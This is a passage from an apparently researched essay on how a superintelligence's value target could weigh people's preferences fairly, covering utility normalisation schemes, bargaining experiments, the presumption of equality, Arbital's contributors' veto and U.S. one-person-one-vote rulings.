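The usual remedy is *normalisation*, which puts everyone's preferences on one scale before adding them. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved in *Relative Utilitarianism* that adding these values is the only method that satisfies weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice.

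This result helps defenders of uniqueness because May's theorem covered only two options. In an earlier paper, *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon (1995) derived the same rule from different axioms and suggested that it could count as a generalisation of May's theorem to more options. The rule gives each person a weight of one divided by the range of their utilities. Dhillon's proof derives a way to compare different people's utilities without assuming one at the start. If any single axiom is responsible for this comparison, Dhillon thinks it must be anonymity, May's equality condition, because it rules out using different scales for different people.

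Karni and Weymark also reach range normalisation, but by a more openly moral argument. They add to Harsanyi's assumptions the condition that society should be indifferent when only two people care about a choice and they disagree with equal strength. To measure that strength, they choose the 0-to-1 scale as a normative judgement. They accept that this scale treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if some people have more, and they don't claim that it is the only way to measure strength of preference.

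The economist Amartya Sen had already objected that range normalisation has no special claim to be fair, because other scales are just as symmetric. For example, we could set each person's worst option at 0 and make the values of all their options add up to 1.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord agree that range normalisation is the wrong choice, but they think there is a right one. Their article is mostly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, though they intend the argument to apply to comparisons between people as well. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family with a lie. Range normalisation treats the lie as being as bad on the second theory as ten billion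 lives of agony are on the first. Even at 1%, the ban on lying then outweighs saving her family, so she has to tell the truth.

People can differ in the same way. Someone who divides all futures into acceptable and unacceptable uses the whole scale in almost every important choice, while someone who makes finer distinctions uses it only when their best and worst futures are both at stake. C does well under range normalisation in the example because C is the first kind of person and A and B are the second.

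Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore try to define an "equal say". One approach is to measure how far a set of values is from complete indifference, since someone who was indifferent between all options would have no say in the result. The other borrows from the study of elections and asks how much a little extra support for a view can be expected to change. Each approach leads to more than one rule:

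| Meaning of "equal say" | What the rule makes equal | Winner in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal straight-line distance from indifference | Variance (the square of the standard deviation) | X |
| Equal distance, adding up the differences for every option | Average distance from the median option | X |
| Equal distance, counting only the largest difference | Range | Y |
| Equal chance of changing the result | Average difference between two options | X |
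| Equal expected benefit from changing the result | Variance | X |

They tentatively prefer variance normalisation because it is the only rule that both approaches produce, in each case from the version they find most natural. That is a sensible way to choose, but negotiators would need to find the same versions natural. A collaborator on the same project was gloomier in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, writing that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

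Together, these theorems give little support to the claim of uniqueness. Range normalisation is the only rule that satisfies one list of axioms, but variance normalisation is the only rule that satisfies another. That leaves at least two candidates, and a focal point needs to be the only option of its kind.

### Options that nobody wants

Both kinds of normalisation also depend on which options are on the list, including options that nobody would choose. Dhillon and Mertens openly accept this. They argue that if we infer how strongly someone prefers one thing to another from their preferences over lotteries, we have to compare both things with other alternatives.

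Suppose we add a fifth future, V, to the original four. A and B think V is as bad as W, while C thinks it is as far below W as Y is above W. On the 0-to-1 scale, C's score for V is 0, C's scores for W and X rise to 0.5, and C's scores for Y and Z stay at 1. The total for X rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the total for Y stays at 2.1, so X now wins. Adding a future that nobody wanted has halved C's influence over the choice between X and Y.

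Variance normalisation has a similar problem, because the winner can depend on an option that has no chance of winning. X wins when Z is an option, but if we replace Z with a second future that all three people find as worthless as W, Y beats X by 4.94 to 4.77.

So whoever writes the list of options could change the result without changing anyone's weight. A superintelligence could bring about a vast range of futures, some of them horrible, and it isn't obvious which ones belong on the list. Under range normalisation, the people with the most to fear from the worst options would lose influence over the choice among the other options.

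People could also lie about their preferences. If A falsely said that Y and Z were worthless, Y's total in the original example would fall from 2.1 to 1.55 and X would win. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalisation of this kind is immune to lying, except one that lets a single person dictate the result. A system that could read people's real preferences would avoid this problem, but it would still need a list of options.

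### One person against billions

Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to the random-dictator lottery. Cederborg has a different objection to variance normalisation. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a hypothetical person, Bob, who wants the AI's successor to have one exact design. Bob gives that design the highest possible value and every other option the lowest.

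Suppose there are N options, and Bob values his favourite at 1 and the rest at 0. His standard deviation is then about 1/√N, and dividing his values by it makes the gap between his favourite and the rest about √N. An ordinary person, whose values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, has a standard deviation of about 0.29 however many options there are, so the same division makes the gap between their best and worst options about 3.5.

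Now suppose that all 8.3 billion other people share the same favourite and think Bob's is the worst option on the list. Their combined weight against him is about 29 billion. Bob outweighs them if √N is larger than that, which takes a little over 800 billion billion options. Seventy yes-or-no questions about the future have more possible combinations of answers than that, and with that many options Bob would get his way even if he wanted everyone else to suffer.

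Cederborg notes that Bob also wins under methods that equalise the average distance from the median or the average difference between options. These two methods and variance normalisation are the three that seemed to do better than range normalisation in cases like Sophie's. Range normalisation easily prevents Bob from winning, since nobody's preference between two options can count for more than 1.

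Few people, if any, are as single-minded as Bob, but one in a population of billions would be enough to cause the problem, and someone nearly as single-minded could still have the influence of millions. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord could reply that they were mainly interested in moral theories, and Cederborg agrees that the problem doesn't arise for a person choosing among a few actions. For a superintelligence, though, the problem looks like a decisive objection to variance normalisation in its simple form.

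### Majorities and spite

Counting votes avoids the need to compare strengths of preference, but it can let a majority severely hurt a minority to satisfy a mild preference. Cederborg's example is a majority of 51% who agree about everything and would find it sort of nice to see the other 49% hurt as much as possible. Many voting rules always choose an option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote, and any such rule would give this majority what it wants. In ordinary politics, people who barely cared about hurting a minority wouldn't risk a civil war over it. A superintelligence that followed the vote could remove that risk.

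A lottery gives the minority some protection. In one version of CEV, everyone has a delegate who negotiates on the assumption that a randomly chosen person's wishes will decide everything if talks fail. The 49% would have a 49% chance of winning that lottery, so the majority would have to offer them something. Yudkowsky borrowed this "parliamentary" model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had proposed it for weighing moral theories.

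But people also have reason to offer more to the spiteful than to the harmless. In Arbital's case, the 1% who want to create a hell for everyone else can demand everything, because that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Milder spite also increases what they can demand. If hell is h times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 0.01h to the other 99%. If the value of resources is proportional to their amount, the 99% should accept any deal that leaves them at least that much. The 1% can therefore demand up to 1% × (1 + h) of everything, which is 1% if they are harmless (h = 0), 11% if h is 10, and 51% if h is 50.

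Cederborg stresses that people gain more power here the more harm they want to do. The desire must be sincere, because the delegates know what everyone wants and would see through a bluff. Besides dropping the lottery, Yudkowsky conceded that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the flaw and scream about it, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

The obvious repairs don't work either. Removing the lottery lets the 51% do as they like again. If the lottery stays but delegates may propose only actions that make nobody worse off, Cederborg argues that they would have nothing to vote on, because among billions of people every option, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off.

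Cederborg thinks these failures have a common cause. If Steve, an ordinary person, has the same influence over the AI as everyone else, he has no more say than any stranger over what the AI aims to do to him. Cederborg argues that this would make it rational for Steve to oppose the project, however fairly it combined everyone's wishes.

### Equal chips or equal money

Dividing resources would give Steve something of his own. Each person could get an equal share of the superintelligence's available resources and decide how to use it. Bob would get one share like everyone else, and nobody would have to compare how strong people's preferences are. The parties would need rules to stop people from using their shares to hurt others, but countries already have laws like that.

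Equal shares of resources can be worth very different amounts to the people who get them. Someone who wants a comfortable life might need only a tiny part of a share, while someone who wants to save every wild animal from suffering might achieve almost nothing with a whole one. The parties could divide the resources equally or try to divide the benefits equally, and either could naturally be called equality. Economists have tested what people do when two kinds of equality conflict like this, although with much smaller prizes.

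In *Two-Person Bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974), pairs of students divided 60 poker chips. Each chip was worth 2 cents to one player and 1 cent to the other, and neither got anything unless they agreed. An equal split of the chips would have given them 60 cents and 30 cents. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the player who got 2 cents per chip and 40 to the other, so each made 40 cents.

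Nash's solution, which ignores the units in which each player's payoff is measured, predicts 30 chips each. Nydegger and Owen set out to test that hypothesis. The players could easily compare what each side got in money, and Nydegger and Owen concluded that people make such comparisons whenever they can, even if theorists consider them meaningless.

In an experiment published in 1979, Roth and Malouf had players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize, which was $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. A player with 40 tickets therefore has a utility of 0.4 on a scale where the prize is 1 and nothing is 0. An equal split of the tickets gives both players the same utility on this range-normalised scale. Equal expected winnings would require 75 tickets for the player with the smaller prize and 25 for the other.

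When players knew only their own prize, they split the tickets almost equally. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets than the other on average, roughly a 67-33 split. Learning each other's prizes only gave the players a second kind of equality to think about. It didn't change what either player could win or how much they wanted it.

Roth and Malouf found the same pattern in a later experiment with chips, published in 1982. When one player's chips were worth 1 cent each and the other's were worth 3 cents, they split the chips almost equally if they didn't know what the other's were worth. If they did know, nearly all the efficient agreements fell between equal chips and equal money. In two of the four versions, 7 of the 12 pairs split the money exactly equally. The players bargained anonymously through computers, which may be why they agreed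 with one another less than the students who sat at a table.

What each player knows also matters. In an experiment by Roth and Murnighan (*The Role of Information in Bargaining*, 1982), one player could win $20 and the other $5. The agreements depended mostly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes, presumably because that player had more to gain from bringing them up. Talks failed more often when the players weren't sure what each other knew. This fits Schelling's theory well, since an equality can guide both players only if each expects the other to have it in mind.

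Not every shared number works as a common scale. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a 1981 experiment in which the prizes were in chips. In one version, players knew what their own chips were worth but knew only the number of chips in the other side's prize. They could have proposed equal chips and argued for them just as they would have argued for equal money, but they split the lottery tickets about equally instead. Money apparently worked as a common scale because people were used to comparing it.

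Roth and Schoumaker then showed that people can learn either kind of equality. Players with prizes of $40 and $10 first bargained with 15 opponents who were secretly a computer program. This trained some groups to expect equal tickets and others to expect equal expected winnings. Both kept to what they had learned in ten further rounds against real people, who could see each other's recent records. In the rounds that ended in agreement, the $40 players got an average of 49.7% of the tickets after training towards equal tickets and 27.3% after training towards equal expected winnings, compared with 43.2% without training. Untrained players also failed to agree somewhat more often, in 15 of 50 rounds compared with 9 of 50 in each trained group, though that difference could easily be chance.

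Bargainers other than American students in the 1970s have also favored equal money. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) had 210 people in Paris and Tokyo bargain over virtual hens, which laid more eggs on some farms than on others. Equal money was the most common agreement, and Nash's solution predicted the results poorly.

A negotiation over a superintelligence would be more like the rounds with hidden prizes, since nobody knows what a share of the future is worth to anyone else. That probably favours equal votes or equal resources, which everyone can count, over equal satisfaction of preferences. Normalised utilities would be at a particular disadvantage, because they would be even less familiar to diplomats than chips were to the students. This matters for CEV, which depends on some scale of that kind because it counts how strongly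 people care.

### Settling the scale later

Defenders can reasonably reply that the parties could agree now that everyone counts equally and choose the scale later, much as Arbital's two physicists could agree on a method before they had an answer. Agreeing on equality would rule out dictators, weights based on wealth and extra votes for programmers. It would also be easier while nobody knew whether they were in A's position or C's.

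But the choice they put off would decide between X and Y, and the method they used to make it could decide the result too. If A, B and C held a majority vote on the scale, A and B would choose variance normalisation because it gives them X. If the choice had to be unanimous, C could block variance normalisation and A could block range normalisation. If they left it to the developers, the developers could pick the scale and list of options that suited them best, and still say truthfully that everyone had a weight of 1/n.

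Waiting would also end the ignorance that made the first agreement possible, because once someone can calculate what each scale would produce, every party will know which one to fight for. That is a strong reason to choose the scale and the weights together. The main reason against it is that people don't yet understand the scales well. Bob can capture the one that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommended after careful work, and the flaw in Yudkowsky's lottery went unnoticed until Cederborg found it. The parties could reduce both risks by testing scales on invented populations, where nobody can tell which side they would be on, but they would have to do it before anyone could run the calculation on real people.

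## Whether only unequal weights need justifying

If developer A asks for its staff to have twice as much weight per person as everybody else, the other parties will want to know why. They probably won't ask for a reason if A proposes the same weight for everybody. Defenders of equal weighting think this makes the rule stand out, because anyone who proposes unequal weights has to win an argument for them. They rely on the *presumption of equality*, the principle that unequal treatment needs a justification and equal treatment doesn't.

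### A cake for ten people

Isaiah Berlin (1961), in *Aristotelian Society Synopses II*, illustrates the presumption with a cake to be divided among ten people. In his view, giving each person a tenth seems self-evidently right and needs no defence, while any other division calls for special reasons.

In a radio interview, *Equality, Liberty and Variety* (1974), Berlin considered the idea that reason itself requires equal treatment and did not find it very cogent. A rule that sent everyone with red hair to prison would treat everybody under it alike, so following a rule consistently isn't enough for equality. He thought people cut a cake into equal slices because they want equality for its own sake, as they want love or art.

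If people choose equal slices without needing an argument, each can expect the others to do the same, so equal division would work quite well as a focal point. But Berlin also wrote that the formula "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one" is neither self-evident nor universally believed.

The philosopher Stefan Gosepath (2014), in *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, tries to supply the missing argument. In his version, everyone must get equal treatment unless relevant differences justify something else "through generally acceptable reasons". He compares this to a criminal trial, where the prosecutor has to prove guilt and the accused doesn't have to prove innocence. His argument goes roughly like this:

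1. Justice requires adequate and impartial consideration of everyone's claims, so a just distribution can't be arbitrary.
2. A distribution is justified only if free and equal people could rationally agree to it.
3. If shares are unequal, somebody gets less than somebody else and can ask for a reason.
4. If there is no reason that everyone could accept, the unequal shares are arbitrary, and only equal ones are left.

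Stark (2018) points out in *The Presumption of Equality* that people's equal moral worth is compatible with several distributions, including a lottery in which the winner takes everything. A lottery for sole control of a superintelligence would give every living person the same chance, one in 8.3 billion. Gosepath replies that the losers could ask why they should accept less because of a draw. He allows lotteries when people agree to them or when the good can't be shared. Influence over a superintelligence can be shared, so his reply works here for anyone who accepts that the losers are owed a reason.

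Gosepath himself acknowledges that the presumption depends on a substantive moral view, and a government that thinks it owes foreigners no explanation can reject step 2. Stark similarly objects that John Rawls defends the presumption only through an imagined social contract, which narrows its appeal. The presumption can help rivals coordinate only if they already think they owe one another reasons.

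### Why differences should need a reason

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, asked why differences between people need justifying. Someone who goes to one cinema instead of the one next door treats the two owners differently, but doesn't owe the second owner an explanation. Nozick argued that most of the distribution in a free society comes about through choices like this, without anyone handing out shares. Ferrara, in *What Is Justice?*, a review of Nozick's book, remarked that people often assume, but rarely argue, that justice means equality. Gosepath concedes much the same about the presumption of equality.

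Nozick allowed that the demand for reasons applies to governments, because a government is a central body that deals with everyone and has no right to act on a whim. A superintelligence would be much more like a government than a filmgoer. Somebody would have to choose its weights, and the choice would affect everyone on Earth, including people who had never bought anything from the developer. So people who agree with Nozick about cinemas can still accept that whoever sets the weights owes everyone else a reason.

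But that might mean any weights need a reason, including equal ones. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins made this objection to Berlin in *Liberalism and Equality* (1956). He recalled that during the Second World War it soon became clear that giving vegetarians, coal miners and invalids the same rations was arbitrary and unfair. He argued that where people's conditions differ a lot, uniform treatment is what needs justifying.

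Watkins's objection is right about rations, because a coal miner obviously needs more food than an invalid. It is less convincing for weights, because it isn't obvious who needs more influence over a superintelligence. To apply the objection, the parties would first have to agree on which differences between people matter.

### Equal by which measure

The law professor Peter Westen (1982) argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* that the real question is always which likenesses matter. On his view, the answer to that question supplies all the content of "treat like cases alike".

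*The Substance of Equality* (Waldron 1991), a review of Westen's later book, illustrates the point with a proposal to count college graduates' votes twice. A liberal might object that votes should be weighted by rationality and that people are equally rational, so their votes should have equal weight. The moral principle in this argument, that weight should follow rationality, doesn't mention equality. If people differ in rationality, the same principle requires unequal votes. An IQ test would show large differences between adults, while a cruder test of whether they can reason at all would show very few. Supporters of the double vote can even claim to treat people equally, since every citizen faces the same educational test.

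Developers could do the same with weights. The rule "one share for every million dollars spent on the system" applies to everybody, and a developer could say that it treats equal contributions equally. Anyone who says that only unequal weights need a defence is assuming that persons are the things to treat equally. The proof from symmetry also needed that assumption.

Waldron accepts much of this but thinks Westen overlooks a deeper idea, which is that whoever chooses a rule should give everybody's interests *equal concern*. His example is the distribution of gas masks in Israel during Iraqi missile attacks. The government issued masks to citizens but not to people in the occupied territories, and said there weren't enough to go around. Waldron compares three rules for scarce masks:

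- Citizens come first. This does nothing for non-citizens.
- Rescue workers come first. Everyone benefits a little, because a paramedic with a mask may save people without one.
- The most vulnerable come first. If people without a sealed room have a 50% chance of being hurt and everyone else has a 10% chance, giving masks to the first group brings their risk down to about 10% too.

Only the first rule, "A's staff get 60%", clearly fails the test of equal concern, because it offers nothing to anyone outside A. Extra weight for safety experts could pass if it made everyone safer. Equal concern is therefore a good way to reject plain favouritism, but it doesn't lead directly to giving each person a weight of 1/n.

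The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction between *equal treatment*, in which everyone gets the same thing, and *treatment as an equal*, in which everyone gets the same concern. In his example, a parent has one dose of medicine and two sick children, one dying and the other merely uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would give them equal chances, but a parent who cared about both equally would give the medicine to the dying child. Westen replied that Dworkin was only preferring one rule of distribution to another. Waldron calls this reply correct but superficial, because equal concern may explain why the rule based on need is better.

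Equal weights can have the same fault as the coin. Suppose a system uses range normalisation to choose which child gets the medicine. If there are only two options, each child scores 1 for getting the medicine and 0 for going without. The totals are equal, so the system might as well toss a coin.

Adding a third future, in which the second child dies too, gives the right answer. The second child's discomfort might then score 0.95, so giving the medicine to the dying child wins by 1.95 to 1. Whether equal weights treat people as equals can therefore depend on the scale and on the list of options.

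### Reasons for a larger share

Gosepath's presumption applies only to what remains after the parties have taken account of all the good reasons for unequal shares, and he accepts that it would not apply at all if those reasons covered everything. So the argument for 1/n works only if there are no good reasons to give some people more weight.

A party asking for more weight in a negotiation seems most likely to argue that its people have more at stake, know more, contributed more, or already have more.

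Bernard Williams (2005) argues in *The Idea of Equality*, first published in 1962, that a reason for giving someone a good has to be relevant to that good, which is a useful test for sorting such reasons. Illness is a reason to give someone medical care, but wealth isn't, even where only the rich can afford treatment. Merit is harder to assess, because people who disagree about who deserves a place at an expensive school usually also disagree about what the school is for.

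Stakes are clearly relevant, since the aim is to serve people's wishes. But a value target that counts how strongly people care already gives more influence to someone with more at stake. Giving that person a larger weight as well would count their stakes twice, unless the scale failed to show the difference, as it did with the two children.

According to Berlin, John Stuart Mill feared that uneducated voters might act irrationally, and he toyed with giving educated people extra votes. CEV removes most of this worry because it is based on what everyone would want if they knew more, so a farmer who never went to school would be at no disadvantage. A party that wanted extra weight for its competence would have to argue that some people would still judge badly after learning everything relevant. That is possible, but no party is likely to accept it about its own people.

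Contribution is harder to dismiss as a reason for unequal weights. If a superintelligence is a product, like a factory, it seems natural for the people who paid for it and built it to have the largest say. If it is more like a government, they deserve a good salary for their work, but not more say over everyone else's future. The parties would disagree about contribution largely because they disagreed about which of these they were building.

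Another problem with weighting people by contribution is that most people never had a real chance to contribute. Williams imagines a society whose warriors all come from rich families. Reformers open the job to anyone who passes a test of strength, but the rich still win nearly every place because the poor are underfed. The rich say they are excluding people for being weak, not for being poor, and Williams thinks most people would find that defence feeble. Similarly, a developer could say that anyone was free to help build the system, but that would mean little to someone who grew up without electricity.

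These replies seem good enough to make the first three reasons disputed, but they can't be expected to persuade every developer. It therefore matters whether a disputed reason is enough to defeat the presumption. Gosepath's phrase "generally acceptable reasons" suggests that it isn't. If the phrase means reasons everyone actually accepts, almost no unequal proposal can succeed, because anyone who would lose from it can reject the reasons for it. But powerful parties would then have little reason to adopt the presumption. If it means reasons people *could* rationally accept, which is closer to Gosepath's view, each party will probably think its own reason qualifies.

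A more practical defence of the presumption works better here. Gosepath mentions that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit defended it as a way to overcome a stalemate. If A stresses its spending and B stresses its population, neither can expect the other to give in. Equal weights would let them stop arguing without deciding who was right, so neither would gain anything from a reason the other disputed.

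This works only if the parties turn to equality when they are stuck, and other presumptions may compete with it. Waldron imagines a father who finds a wrecked playroom and can prove that three of his four children are guilty, but has mixed evidence about the fourth. He would punish all four alike if he presumed equality, but would spare the fourth if he presumed innocence. Rival developers have another default, which is to leave everything as it is.

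### A dictator who wants to wrong nobody

The new dictator in the Arbital critic's example could also leave everything as it was. The only other option was to divide all resources equally among living people, and the critic saw no simple account of which was right.

Suppose Rosa has 91 units of wealth and the other nine people in the dictator's world have 1 each. If the dictator gives everyone 10, Rosa loses 81 and can ask what she did to deserve it. If the dictator does nothing, the other nine can ask why Rosa should have 91 tomorrow just because she has 91 today. Rosa compares her share with what she had before, while the others compare theirs with hers.

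The dictator could ignore Rosa if equality needed no reason, and could ignore everyone else if the status quo needed none. Gosepath denies that the status quo is exempt. Anyone who can change a situation owes a justification for leaving it alone, so a dictator who does nothing has still made a choice. If nobody can justify Rosa's 91, Gosepath thinks society may take the excess and share it out.

Nozick would look first at how Rosa got her wealth. On his view, her holdings are just if they came from free exchanges between consenting adults, beginning from a just starting position, and the dictator would then be wrong to take them. But if she stole her 91, she has no right to it under his theory. So the dictator has to investigate before either keeping the status quo or changing it, and neither option is quite exempt from justification.

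The status quo has a practical advantage. Watkins observed that inequalities tend to arise without intervention, whereas people usually have to introduce equality deliberately. Keeping the status quo also requires no agreement, so if talks end while negotiators are still arguing about who owes whom a justification, it remains in place without anyone having justified it.

For a superintelligence, though, "do nothing" could mean giving people weights that follow their present wealth and power, letting whichever developer finishes first choose the target, or building no superintelligence at all. Each option keeps something as it is now, but they would lead to very different futures. The parties also can't leave existing shares of influence over a superintelligence in place, because nobody has one yet. The status quo is therefore a much less obvious default here than it is for the dictator, and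 the nine people's complaint looks stronger than Rosa's.

The parties could also let people keep what they have and share only what is new. Suppose a superintelligence adds 9,900 units to Rosa's world, and everyone gets 990. Rosa ends up with 1,081 and the others with 991 each. She has lost nothing, but she has about 1.09 times as much as each of the others, down from 91 times. This answers both complaints fairly well, at least for resources.

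It would satisfy Rosa less if she valued her power over the other nine, and governments often value that kind of advantage. The developers would also object that the extra 9,900 wasn't a windfall, since they built the system that produced it. Bargaining experiments can test whether people treat earned money differently from a windfall, but the presumption alone doesn't settle what the developers deserve.

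### The contributors' veto

Arbital's veto for contributors tests whether advocates of equal weight apply the presumption to themselves. In Arbital's example, Fred funds the project, Grace works on it, and Evelyn has decided not to oppose it. They plan to give all of humanity equal weight, but worry that 90% of people might still want artificial people as slaves after extrapolation. Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem.

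Arbital argues that the usual reasons for sharing control would then fail. Being fair to the 90% would mean being unfair to their victims. The 90% hadn't supported the project, so ignoring them wouldn't betray any supporters. Fred, Grace and Evelyn couldn't regard the majority's wishes as wiser than their own. Counting how strongly people care wouldn't help either, because the majority would enjoy being god-emperors so much that they'd outweigh even a strong minority.

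Arbital's answer is to give the contributors a veto, weighted by contribution. They can reject the result of extrapolating everyone equally, but they can't amend it. If they reject it, a second extrapolation leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others. A second rejection leads to a shutdown.

Two precautions limit the veto's effects. Before extrapolating everyone, the system removes any worry about the later check, so that the check can't influence what they choose. It also removes any thought of what the contributors might gain by refusing, so they can't threaten a veto until the others offer more, as a negotiator with a veto usually can.

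Fred's say in the check is still a privilege, because a subsistence farmer doesn't get one. Under the presumption of equality, someone owes the farmer a reason. One of the two reasons Arbital offers is that people who build something needn't let others use it against them, and if they would regret having built it, fairness doesn't oblige them to turn it on.

The other reason supports the second extrapolation. Suppose Alice, who didn't contribute, demands that the system include the part of her that would trample on everyone else if it could. If acting without regard for others is acceptable, the contributors can leave that part out without regard for her. If it isn't, she shouldn't ask them to include it. This is probably the best justification for unequal power in the proposal, because Alice can't reject it without giving up her demand. It comes close to Gosepath's standard of a reason that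 everyone could accept.

But that argument doesn't cover everything the contributors can do. They may reject a result because it permits slavery, or because it offends some value that only they hold. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who are horrified by the output of their own CEV because the future contains so few glorious deaths in battle. Extrapolating the contributors' volition would correct their factual mistakes. But the selfish-bastards problem rests on the assumption that terrible values can survive extrapolation, and if they can survive in 90% of humanity, they can also survive in Fred and Grace.

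A veto is also more than a safeguard, because it could change the outcome a great deal. If selfish wishes made up 90% of the influence on some question, excluding them would let the other 10% decide it, with ten times its previous weight. That may be very good when the question is slavery.

Weighting the contributors also brings back the arguments that equal weights were meant to avoid. Arbital suggests that contribution might combine how much people did, how much anyone could reasonably have expected them to achieve, and how much of what was possible they actually did. A funder, an engineer and a regulator who allowed the project would each prefer a different mix.

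Rival developers would have even more to argue about. If A has contributed 60% of a joint project and B 40%, deciding the check by a simple weighted majority would give A control and B no veto. B would probably insist that both developers approve, but they would then be counting developers instead of people. A could also point out that the advocates of equal weights had already accepted contribution as a reason for extra power, and ask why it should justify a veto but not a larger share.

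A fair answer to A is that preventing a catastrophe is easier to justify to everyone than getting more of what one wants. Yudkowsky built a similar idea into his original design by making it easier for people's extrapolated wishes to prevent things than to make specific things happen, and he gave everyone this protection equally. Advocates who wanted to avoid any privilege could rely on that protection alone, or they could let all living people vote on the result with equal weight, though if 90% of humanity really did want slaves, they would vote to approve.

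## One person, one vote and universal human rights as precedents

Negotiators who can't agree on which shares need justifying can still copy a rule people already use. Defenders of equal weighting point to two such rules. Most countries give each voter one vote, and nearly every government accepts, at least on paper, that all humans have equal rights. Habryka thinks extending one person, one vote to a superintelligence would be a relatively small step. Whether he is right depends on what these rules make equal and how the powerful came to accept them.

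### Georgia's county units

In the early 1960s, Georgia's Democrats chose their candidates for governor by county. Whoever came first in a county took all of its "unit votes". Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, had 556,326 residents and six unit votes, while Echols County had 1,876 residents and two. Each unit vote represented 92,721 people in Fulton and 938 in Echols, so one person in Echols had as much influence as 99 in Fulton.

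The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gray v. Sanders* (1963) ended Georgia's county unit system and made "one person, one vote" a legal principle. The justices held that once a state has chosen the area that will elect someone, everyone who takes part must have an equal vote, whatever their race, sex, job or income and wherever in the area they live. They added that giving each county units in exact proportion to its population wouldn't have been enough. A candidate with 6,000 of a county's 10,000 votes would still have taken all of its units, and the other 4,000 votes would have counted for nothing. A value target that weighted each government by its population, and let the government decide how to use that weight, would have the same fault.

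Two U.S. Supreme Court rulings in 1964 took the principle further. *Wesberry v. Sanders* concerned Georgia, where the Fifth Congressional District had 823,680 people and the Ninth had 272,154, but each elected one member of the House of Representatives. The Court held that one person's vote for the House must be worth as much as another's, as nearly as is practicable. *Reynolds v. Sims* concerned Alabama, which hadn't redrawn its legislative districts since 1900 and whose largest state senate district had about 41 times as many people as its smallest. The Court applied the principle to both houses of every state legislature. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres," a line included in the National Constitution Center's excerpts from the ruling.

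Warren's line gives defenders of equal weighting some support. Symmetry alone doesn't determine whether negotiators should treat people, states or dollars as the units, but here a court considered several candidates and chose people.

But the justices required equal weight for people only within a single state. Alabama had proposed a senate with one member per county and argued that it was copying the U.S. Senate, which gives every state two seats. The Court rejected the comparison because counties had never been sovereign, whereas the Senate came out of a bargain between states that considered themselves sovereign. Governments negotiating over a superintelligence would be much more like those states than like Alabama's counties.

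The way votes came to be weighted equally is also discouraging. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg recalled that people had been moving to the cities for half a century while many states kept their old district maps. Rural legislators benefited from those maps and had little incentive to redraw them. They gave up their extra weight after federal courts began to hear challenges in 1962, and no court could give developers A and B a similar order.

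Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in *Gray*, objected that neither England nor America had ever generally accepted the principle of one person, one vote. He pointed out that the electoral college, which chooses the president, gave an Alaskan about five times as much weight as a New Yorker.

### Residents or voters

Courts that enforce one person, one vote have not fully settled what must be equal. Texas drew its state senate districts to have similar numbers of residents, and the largest and smallest differed by about 8%, which courts normally accept. But some districts had many more children and noncitizens than others, so their numbers of eligible voters differed by over 40%. Sue Evenwel and Edward Pfenninger, who lived in districts with many eligible voters, sued because their votes counted for less.

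Suppose two districts each have 100,000 residents, but the first has 70,000 voters and the second has 50,000. A vote in the second district has 1.4 times the influence of a vote in the first. Texas could redraw the boundary to put more residents in the second district until the numbers of voters matched, but the second district's senator would then have more people to represent. A state can equalize both votes and representation only if every district has the same proportion of voters.

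The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Texas could draw districts with equal numbers of residents rather than equal numbers of voters. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that representatives serve everyone in their district, including children, who have a stake in the schools. She quoted Representative James Blaine's 1866 argument that women, children and others without a vote may have as vital an interest in the laws as voters do. She left open whether a state could equalise the number of voters instead. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but objected that the Court had never given "one person, one vote" a sound basis and, after fifty years, still hadn't decided which right it protects.

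Half a century of litigation has not fully settled what "one person, one vote" requires, so negotiators shouldn't expect the phrase "weight every person equally" to determine whether people get equal votes, equal satisfaction of their preferences or equal resources.

Ginsburg's reasoning helps Arbital's case for counting children, but a child in Texas only gets a senator whom adults elect. The original U.S. Constitution shows how badly counting people who can't vote can go wrong. It counted each enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when it divided House seats among the states, which gave more seats to the states that enslaved them. Under CEV, a child's weight would go to the child's own extrapolated wishes. No electoral system has ever tried that, so extending one person, one vote this way is a bigger step than it sounds.

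### When the parties are states

The bargain that produced the U.S. Senate resembles a negotiation over a value target. Under the Articles of Confederation, the earlier agreement between the states, each state had one vote in Congress regardless of its size. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, James Madison of Virginia, a populous state, wanted representation to follow population. William Paterson of New Jersey replied that sovereign states needed equal votes. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Wesberry* that some delegations threatened to walk out, and that some delegates feared a foreign power would take advantage if they failed to agree. The delegates settled on two chambers, with seats by population in the House and two seats per state in the Senate.

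The half of this deal that counted by population is about the closest match to the example that the sceptic in *Moral Alignment* couldn't think of. But that rule suited Virginia, which had the most people and was among the strongest parties. Equal weighting would benefit the leading AI powers much less. Americans would get about 4% of the influence and Chinese people about 17%, so an American delegation would probably see equal weighting as giving its main rival four times as much influence, much as Delaware saw population-based voting as an advantage for Virginia.

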